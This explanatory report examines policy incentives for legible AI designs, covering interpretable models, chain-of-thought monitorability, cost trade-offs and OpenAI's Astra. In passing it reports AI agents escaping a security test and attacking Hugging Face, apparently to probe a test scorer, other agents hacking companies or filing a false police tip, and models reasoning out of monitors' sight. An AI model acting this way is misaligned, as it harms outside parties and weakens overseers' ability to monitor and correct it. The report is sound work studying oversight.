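# Policy incentives for legible AI model designs

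## What a legible model is, and why a developer might not build one

A legible AI model is designed so that its overseers can follow how it reaches its outputs, because its parts have readable meanings or because it must write out its reasoning in ordinary text. The best-known models today are large language models, which learn to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters, and nobody can tell how a model works simply by reading those numbers. A developer can often make a model easier to inspect, but may have to accept more computing, more expense or worse performance, which together are called the legibility cost. Governments, courts, insurers and buyers can all reward developers for accepting this cost, and without a reward a developer has little commercial reason to do so.

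### Three kinds of legibility

Researchers call a system interpretable by design if people can read its structure from the start. WordNet, a database of English words from 1995, is one of the purest examples. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses it as an illustration. People defined every relation in WordNet by hand, so anyone can find out why it connects "car" with "automobile" by looking up the entry that makes them synonyms.

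Models that learn from data can be legible too. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions and that takes in more than 130 factors.

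A language model has no such rules to print, but it can write down its working before it acts or answers, in text called its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this text to a scratchpad, because a model can do only so much in one step of computation and so writes down an intermediate result, which it then takes back in as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the scratchpad is informative. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can get back to the bottom only as written text. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Because models learn from human writing, people can normally understand that text.

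This guarantees less than it seems to. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. A model could also come to use words in senses that no reader can decode, and some harmful actions take hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede these points and still think the text is worth monitoring. Test results in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* support them. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

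A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has run, and it may not match what the model did. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well but misidentify what caused them. When the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, it relied on a simple model of the tool's scores in which race played a part. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so race could have appeared as a factor in the simple model even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

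Researchers who look inside language models run into similar trouble. ARI describes a tool that separates a model's internal signals into concepts, which researchers then label. One concept, labelled "word starts with the letter S", frequently failed to respond to the word "short". Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts for the UK institute and judged that such methods are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They rated chain of thought the most informative signal that overseers of current models have.

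### Legible to whom

A model can be legible to its developer and to almost nobody else. For example, a company can read its model's whole chain of thought and show customers only the answer. The developer holds the model and its logs. An outside auditor sees what the developer hands over, a regulator sees what the law lets it demand, and users and the public usually see less than either.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gaps. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. There were so many, and they were so long,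 that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw reasoning snippets. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

Korbak and colleagues, however, decline to recommend that developers show chains of thought to users. A company that does so may face legal and reputational pressure to train the text to look safe, and such training could ruin the text as evidence. A policy that rewards legibility therefore has to specify the intended reader, and the best reader may be an auditor rather than the public.

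### Who pays and who benefits

How much a developer gives up to make a model legible depends heavily on the kind of model. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions by more than that. Readable models do take more computing and expert time to build. Language models are a harder case. ARI argues in its guide that a language model as interpretable as WordNet would be nowhere near as capable, because the tangled statistical associations that make these systems hard to read also make them powerful.

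Developers have more reason to use chain of thought, since it makes models more capable as well as easier to follow. But longer reasoning can require more computing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* describes replacing a model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length, which keeps the capability and improves monitorability but uses more computing overall. And if an architecture could reason just as well without writing anything down, and do it more cheaply, developers would have to pay extra for a readable model.

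Much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. If a monitor stops an agent before it breaks into another company's servers, the other company gains most. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents that harmed outsiders: OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Google's Gemini hacked multiple companies, and Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Readable reasoning also helps after an accident. In the Hugging Face case, it let METR's investigators conclude that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, and much less at stealing answers. Other developers can use that finding without paying for it.

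Rudin had already described the same split in criminal justice. A prisoner who serves too long a sentence because of a mistake in a risk score may suffer for years, while the company that sells the score is unaffected. The company also profits from the opacity, because nobody has a clear way to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. She thought better algorithms and training would overcome most obstacles to interpretable models, but that only policy would overcome this one.

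Economists call this kind of situation a market failure. The party that decides does not bear most of the consequences, so it invests too little in something worth having. Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that bears the cost of legibility alone must charge more, earn less or sell a weaker product, and its customers can go to a rival. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) treats this as a coordination problem, in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each may still abandon it for fear that the others will.

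The problem is probably growing. In January 2026, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that technical and commercial pressures could remove this way of seeing how AI models reason. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. A month later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported from the UK institute's own testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. Developers may soon have to devote resources to legibility that once came with capability.

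### When a legible design pays

Suppose a developer is choosing between a legible design and an opaque one for the same job, and cares only about money. It will choose the legible design when:

*extra cost + lost revenue ≤ price premium + fall in expected damages + fall in insurance premiums + saving in compliance cost or delay*

Every term is a difference between the two designs over the same period. Lost revenue is net of what the developer saves by not serving the customers who leave. The price premium is the extra amount buyers will pay because the model is legible. Expected damages include only what the developer would pay itself, since insurance premiums already cover the insured part. The market failure is that the condition omits harm to people who cannot sue or who never find out what happened.

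Each policy lever works on one of these terms:

- Purchasing rules that favour legible models raise the price premium.
- Tax credits lower the extra cost.
- Liability law enlarges the fall in expected damages if courts make developers of opaque models pay more often, or pay more.
- Insurance matters through the fall in premiums, provided insurers charge less for models they can inspect.
- Compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model, change the saving in compliance cost or delay if legible models above the line get lighter duties or a faster review.
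- Safety-case requirements, under which a developer must present a structured and evidenced argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use, change the same term, because readable reasoning can supply evidence that would otherwise cost more to produce.
- Agreements between companies reduce lost revenue, since customers have fewer opaque rivals to go to.

All the numbers in the following example are invented, and each benefit is what the developer would get if the matching lever were in place.

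| Term | Invented amount, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Extra cost | 40 |
| Lost revenue | 20 |
| **Total to repay** | **60** |
| Price premium | 30 |
| Fall in expected damages | 15 |
| Fall in insurance premiums | 5 |
| Saving in compliance cost or delay | 35 |

No single benefit reaches 60, but the price premium and the compliance saving together come to 65, so a purchasing preference combined with a faster review would be enough. Both benefits are needed, because if either is missing, the other three total only 55 or 50.

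If the main rivals also agree to keep their models legible, the developer loses no revenue and has only 40 to recover. The compliance saving of 35 still falls just short on its own, but the 15 from liability brings the total to 50. An agreement among rivals can therefore make it much easier for the other incentives to cover the developer's costs, even if the agreement itself involves no payments.

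Suppose also that the legible design prevents $90 million a year of harm to outsiders. The developer would save $20 million of that in damages and insurance premiums, but the other $70 million wouldn't affect its finances. Society would benefit from spending $40 million to avoid $90 million of harm, and much of the $20 million in lost revenue isn't a loss to society because it goes to competitors. If liability and insurance were the only policy incentives, the developer would still build the opaque model.

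### Design standards and outcome standards

Lawmakers also have to decide what to reward or require. A design standard specifies how a product must be built, while an outcome standard specifies the result and leaves the design open. For example, a building code could require a fire door to be made of solid timber of a certain thickness, or it could require the door to hold back a fire for thirty minutes, whatever its material. The design standard is easier to check, because an inspector can measure the timber with a ruler, but testing the outcome means burning a door.

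In AI, a design standard might require a model to do its long reasoning in readable text, while an outcome standard might require monitors to catch a stated share of the misbehaviour that testers plant. The design standard protects legibility directly, but it can lock in a method that later proves worse than an alternative. Korbak and colleagues raise this worry about firm promises to preserve chain of thought in its current form. They note that training a model's reasoning directly might make the model less monitorable but better behaved, and a strict promise would rule that out. The outcome standard leaves the choice of method open, but it depends on good tests, and the same researchers consider it unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting. The outcome standard also rewards a legible design only where legibility is the cheapest way to pass.

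Rudin's two proposals sit between these types. The stronger one would restrict design by forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions, but only when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban suits risk scores like COMPAS, but it would hardly affect large language models, which have no equally capable interpretable alternative.

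## Legible language models built so far and what they cost

Rudin's proposed ban would apply only where a legible model performs as well as an opaque one, so its reach depends on how well legible models can perform. Several groups have now built language models designed to be legible, and the resulting losses fall into three categories: training compute, the calculation needed to produce a model; inference compute, the calculation needed each time someone uses it; and peak capability, the best performance a design can reach, however much its developer spends. A single figure for the losses from interpretability usually combines all three, although a government would have to compensate for them in different ways.

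### Setting most of the weights to zero

A model's weights set the strength of the connections inside it. In an ordinary transformer nearly all weights are nonzero, so one concept is spread across many neurons and one neuron takes part in many concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the model and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

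The team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, which they call a circuit, that could still perform it with every other component frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same overall prediction error. The quotation mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, carries the type of mark to the end.

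Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause errors, and long lists did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could reduce this gap somewhat, since many neurons currently stop activating during training. But graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which a sparse model's scattered weights do not form. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with such blocks and about 60 trillion without them. Even a purpose-built chip would need extra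 wiring to deliver each weight separately. The team therefore thinks that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and that training a leading model this way is infeasible.

No one has shown that the method works at scale. When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became more capable and easier to read. But they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists that limit and the amount of compute required as unsolved problems.

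*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained on simple children's stories. When a hungry character went looking for something to do, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Forcing a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value cut that probability sharply and made unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's surviving weights individually, which is not true of dense models.

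The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from these models do not reflect what the models really compute. Gao and colleagues had conceded part of this. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant components with the varied values they take in normal use, instead of with their averages. A developer could therefore spend a hundred times as much on a model and still misunderstand how it works.

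There may be a cheaper way to use the method. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translating layers they call bridges between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, and using the results in a safety case. The developer would sell the dense model and keep the sparse one for research, so customers would not face higher running costs or weaker performance. However, customers would again be relying on a post-hoc explanation.

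### Predicting through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model scores its input against a list of concepts that people understand, then bases its prediction on those scores. A model that sorts restaurant reviews might score each one for "slow service" and "good value", then add up the scores. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, found this design competitive with black-box models at classifying text, and sometimes better. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports models of 24 million to 3 billion parameters that encode more than 700 concepts and predict protein sequences about as well as standard models.

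Those projects had the advantage of a limited subject. General text has no agreed list of concepts, and a bottleneck can discard useful information that its list leaves out, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

The company Guide Labs tried it anyway. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a general language model with 8 billion parameters, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, later described how it works. The company first had to make the missing list. Its software labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. It then placed a concept module between the main network and the layer that chooses words. The module splits the network's internal signal into three parts:

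*signal = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder*

The known concepts come from the list, and the model learns three times as many unknown ones without labels. The remainder holds whatever the concepts don't capture. The final layer is linear, so each candidate word's score is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts. An inspector can see how much each concept added, and an operator can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining.

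All this makes only the last step of the calculation readable. The concept module holds about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% form an ordinary opaque network, which largely determines which concepts become active. By Guide Labs' measure, the concepts, including the unknown ones, carried about 88% of the prediction after the main training. The company tried deleting the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but decided the model lost too much capability.

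A commenter in a forum thread, also titled *Steerling-8B*, worried that training internal signals to match labels might make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, because whatever a concept contributes does reach the output, but the concept's label could still be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that training can push extra information into a concept's signal, and tried to prevent this by substituting the correct labels during much of training.

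To measure the penalty for legibility, the company trained pairs of small models on the same data, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of training compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. This is the best evidence so far that the penalty for legibility need not keep growing, but results from the smallest models weaken it. In a model of 10 million parameters, the module takes up about 89% of the parameters. The researchers admit that this handicap makes the concept models seem to improve unusually fast as they grow. It also makes a constant penalty hard to distinguish from a slowly growing one. Their better forecasting method also predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly lower than the actual 2.72.

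At full size, the company compared Steerling with other developers' models instead of an opaque twin. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. The gap was wider for models trained to follow instructions. Steerling's version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged about 45%.

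These gaps do not show whether legibility hurt performance, or by how much, because Steerling also had less compute, and Guide Labs blames an unsuitable training schedule and a shortage of mathematics and code in the data as well. The company did not use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind today's reasoning models, so it has not shown that the concepts would survive it. Instruction training alone nearly doubled the company's measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts, although two other measures of interpretability improved.

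Smaller projects have tried other structures. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits a model's internal signal into two streams and restricts how its attention heads can mix information. With 29 million parameters, the most readable version had 8% higher prediction error than a standard design, and the version Kerce and Fox recommend had 2.5% higher error. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with components that come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", without anyone labelling them. The computation these components need grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the length. A more readable component can therefore need less computation, at least on long documents.

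### Letting a smaller model reason for longer

None of these designs relies on the chain of thought for legibility. In December 2025 OpenAI estimated what developers give up to get a legible chain of thought, using 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total. Some tests changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. In a third group, the monitor had to predict a measurable result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

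OpenAI then trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute (the compute used to learn from text before later refinement). It trained each one further with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured capability by the average pass rate on three difficult test sets. At equal capability, the smaller models were generally easier to monitor, probably because a larger model does more calculation for each token it writes and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

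"Monitorability tax" is OpenAI's term for the drawback of switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer. The drawback depends on the alternative. The small model uses more inference compute than the large model run at low effort. If the large model instead used that same compute to reason for longer, it would be slightly more capable than the small model but much harder to monitor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and answers in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses one unit per token but needs 15,000 tokens, so it uses 50% more compute per answer. The user may also wait longer, a delay that OpenAI left out of its comparison. The actual amount of extra compute depends on the pair of models and the reasoning effort chosen.

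OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests also covered much the same subjects as the training. Even with a long chain of thought to read, monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

A cheaper method might make existing models easier to monitor. OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had relied on a hint, and gave the new reasoning to the monitor. This improved monitorability, particularly when the original reasoning was short. The follow-up answers were less useful than the reasoning behind them, so a company would have to keep access to both. It would pay for the extra compute only when it wanted to examine an answer more closely.

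All of this assumes that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Recurrent depth weakens that assumption by letting a model run the same layers several times per token.

### Whether the accuracy trade-off is a myth

Rudin argues against the trade-off on the grounds that when data are noisy, many different models will make about equally accurate predictions, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that such sets are large in practice. They add that two models with nearly identical accuracy can yield opposite explanations of the same feature. This strengthens Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation, because even a perfect explanation describes just one of many models the developer could have ended up with.

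The argument works best for tables of data, where columns such as age and number of prior offences are ready-made concepts that a short rule can combine. A language model receives strings of tokens and has to form most of its concepts itself. Many language models are surely equally good, but people may not be able to read any of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

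Rudin's argument seems to carry over to narrow language tasks. Sun and colleagues' classifiers performed about as well as black boxes when people could list the relevant concepts in advance, much as they can in credit scoring. For general-purpose models, the evidence suggests that the argument fails, or at least that there is a trade-off that depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Making the last step readable added about 4% to Steerling's parameters, whereas making whole circuits readable multiplied compute by at least 100. The experiments differ too much in size and method to give a precise curve, but models described as "interpretable" clearly vary widely in the extra resources they need.

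### What each cost would require from policy

| Design | Largest scale shown | Training compute | Inference compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Unlikely ever to reach the frontier |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Module is 4% of parameters, plus labelling | Module is 4% of parameters | Small penalty in matched small models, unmeasured at full size |
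| Small model, longer reasoning (OpenAI) | Models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute | Less for the smaller model | More, by an amount that varies | Slightly lower for the same inference compute |

Suppose an invented developer's opaque model costs $100 million to train and $400 million a year to run. A concept module that added 4% to both would cost $4 million once and $16 million a year, plus the labelling. A smaller model that reasoned for longer, using 50% more inference compute, would add $200 million a year. A weight-sparse model that needed a hundred times the compute would cost $10 billion to train and $40 billion a year to run, if anyone could build it. The policy benefits in the earlier invented example, $85 million a year, would easily cover the concept module, but less than half the cost of the longer reasoning and a negligible share of the cost of the weight-sparse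 model.

A one-off payment, such as a research grant or a tax credit, suits a one-off cost. Labelling is a good candidate because a government could fund a public library of concepts for every developer to use. The extra training compute is less of a one-off cost, because companies keep replacing their models and would pay it each time.

Inference costs grow with use, so a grant that covers the first year may be far too small once the product succeeds. A price premium works better because its revenue also grows with use. A developer could also limit these costs by using the more monitorable model only for risky work, such as running agents with access to sensitive computer systems.

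Lost capability is harder to repay, and a lot depends on whether it is a delay or a ceiling. Suppose a legible design always needs *k* times as much compute for the same performance, and the effective computing power available to developers grows by a factor of *g* each year. The legible design then trails by:

*delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g*

If *g* is 3, a design that needs 4% more compute is about two weeks behind, and one that needs 100 times as much is more than four years behind. The delay persists even as the legible models improve. Two weeks would hardly matter to most customers, but a company that fell four years behind its rivals would lose nearly all of its customers. To use such a design, it would need a rule or an agreement that also bound its rivals.

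If there is a limit to how capable weight-sparse models can become, waiting will not get lawmakers past it. On present evidence, a law that required these models for every purpose would ban advanced language models. Lawmakers could reasonably require such a design only for narrow tasks that a small model can already do well.

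## OpenAI's Astra and reasoning that is not written down

Leading commercial models have no sparse circuits or named concepts to inspect, so overseers mostly rely on the chain of thought, which is informative only as long as a model needs to write out its reasoning. In September 2026, a news report claimed that OpenAI had reduced this need in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, by using recurrent depth. The tradeoffs of keeping reasoning readable had until then been discussed mostly in research papers, but OpenAI appeared to have faced them in a commercial product.

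### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token, and only the token it writes carries a result back to the first layer for the next pass. Suppose a model has four layers, each able to do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes ten steps that each need the result of the one before. The first pass completes step four, and the model writes down the result. The second pass continues from there to step eight, and the third finishes the problem. Two intermediate results therefore appear in the text, where an overseer can read them. Making each layer wider wouldn't help here, because the model could do more things at once but still couldn't start step five until step four was done.

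A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends its internal signal through the same layers more than once before writing each token. If the invented model runs its four layers three times per token, it has twelve steps, which is enough to solve the whole problem and write only the answer.

Hashim explains that looping appeals to developers commercially because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. A 60-layer model that runs twice does as many sequential steps as a 120-layer model, but the developer stores only 60 layers of parameters. The second run takes extra computing power, but the total may still fall if the model then writes less. As an invented example, an ordinary 60-layer model that needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem runs a layer 180,000 times. If the looped version needs only 1,000 tokens, it runs a layer 120,000 times, a third less,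 and the user probably gets the answer sooner. A developer that keeps the ordinary design could give up that saving. This is the reverse of OpenAI's monitorability tax, where a small model uses extra compute to reason at greater length in text.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Opaque serial depth measures how much a model can do in sequence without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without a readable intermediate step. For a model that loops all its layers, a rough version is:

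*opaque serial depth ≈ layers × passes before the next readable token*

| Invented model | Passes before readable text | Depth in layers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, ordinary | 1 | 60 |
| 120 layers, ordinary | 1 | 120 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 2 | 120 |
| 60 layers, looped four times | 4 | 240 |
| 60 layers, reasoning in internal signals for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 60,000 |

The model in the last row feeds its internal signal back in place of each word of its chain of thought, so it may never have to write down any reasoning. Researchers call this hidden reasoning "neuralese". A model that loops two or four times is much closer to an ordinary transformer than to the model in the last row.

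Layers are a crude unit because one layer may contain more sequential work than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore break the whole computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons. The first hidden layer contributes 2 steps, the second 4 and the output 3, for a total of 9.

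Using the same method, they estimated that Google's Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490 and Gemma 3 27B at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. Ordinary growth in model size has therefore done fairly little to reduce legibility. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that the depth of openly available models had risen slowly over recent years. By its slightly different count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

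The measure depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't interpret the information carried from one pass to the next, but only 1.1 times if they can. A law that capped depth would have to define in advance what counts as readable, because developers would otherwise choose the definition that favoured them.

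Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule under which, roughly, a model's written tokens count as readable if it learned their meanings from human material such as text or code, and if its developer has neither added new kinds of output nor trained it to treat the tokens as a code for something else. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training plan can apply the rule before training starts. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable if it turns into gibberish during ordinary training. A low depth means that long reasoning has to come out as tokens, but people may not be able to understand them.

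### From the 2025 warning to Astra's release

Korbak and colleagues had foreseen the problem in a July 2025 position paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK institute and several research groups. They called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and listed new architectures among the things that could destroy it, because a model that reasons in internal signals might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

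In non-binding recommendations, they asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. Under these recommendations, a developer considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought might weigh whether to go ahead at all, then record the decision in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release.

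On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, another co-author, responded with a string of expletives.

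OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the 2025 paper, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim reads the comparison as an argument that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in a single step. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

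OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported that the company disputed The Information's story. OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that it had not intended this. The architecture therefore remains unconfirmed. Two months later, Sheffield and colleagues still relied only on press reports. They called the cause of Astra's much lower monitorability unclear, but thought the public evidence was consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

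Pachocki's figure is also less reassuring because it compares Astra with GPT-4, which may understate the increase in depth over the model Astra replaced. Sheffield and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If, for example, GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units, Astra's immediate predecessor 70 and Astra 190, Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4 but 2.7 times as deep as its predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold jump possible.

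### What later measurements found

On 10 November, OpenAI published a study, co-authored by Pachocki, of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by other models affect monitorability. The study measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. A model that scores high on either test could leave less for an overseer to find in its chain of thought.

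Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, which supports the critics' basic worry about designs like recurrent depth. But lower perplexity, meaning more accurate prediction of ordinary text after pretraining, improved it too. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI describes both unwritten reasoning and control over the chain of thought as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

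The result on perplexity is hard to address through policy. A developer can decide not to loop its layers, but the purpose of pretraining is to predict text well, and no developer will choose to do that badly. In a forum post from 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity go on to do more without written reasoning, and argues that architectural improvements can add to the effect. If that is right, a ban on recurrent depth would slow the loss of legibility but not stop it.

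The UK institute's results, from Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, followed on 2 December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains them for a wider audience. One experiment tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The researchers expressed difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need.

Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The earlier models that the institute had tested could only solve problems of up to about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model took.

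The increase is nearly sevenfold, while Astra's depth probably grew by a factor of three at most. The two numbers needn't match, since a student's 40 minutes include false starts and slow arithmetic, and a better-trained model may do more in each layer. Still, the comparison weakens Pachocki's defence. He offered a limit on depth as evidence that Astra has to write its reasoning down, but a model within that limit did far more reasoning without writing it down than any the institute had tested before.

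The experiment can't show that recurrent depth was responsible, because Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways. It also covers only mathematics, where problems are self-contained. Korbak and colleagues thought that the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would probably take long planning, which may require much more reasoning than 40 minutes of a student's work. They also warned that fewer dangerous tasks would require written reasoning as models learned to do more of it internally, and the institute's figures support that prediction.

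A regulator could cap a model's depth, a design standard that an inspector could check before the developer spent anything on training. It could also limit what a model can solve without writing down its reasoning. This outcome standard is closer to what overseers care about, but nobody can test it until the developer has paid to train the model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, and after Astra neither seems likely to be enough alone.

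### A cautious step or the start of a race

The main argument for calling Astra a cautious step is that two passes through 60 layers are as deep as one pass through 120, and nobody would have raised an alarm over a 120-layer model. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* uses Pachocki's figure to guess that Astra loops three or four times. Academic researchers have gone much further, training a model called Huginn with up to 32 loops and running it with 64. Loop counts in academic models have not clearly risen over the years, so adding loops may quickly stop improving performance.

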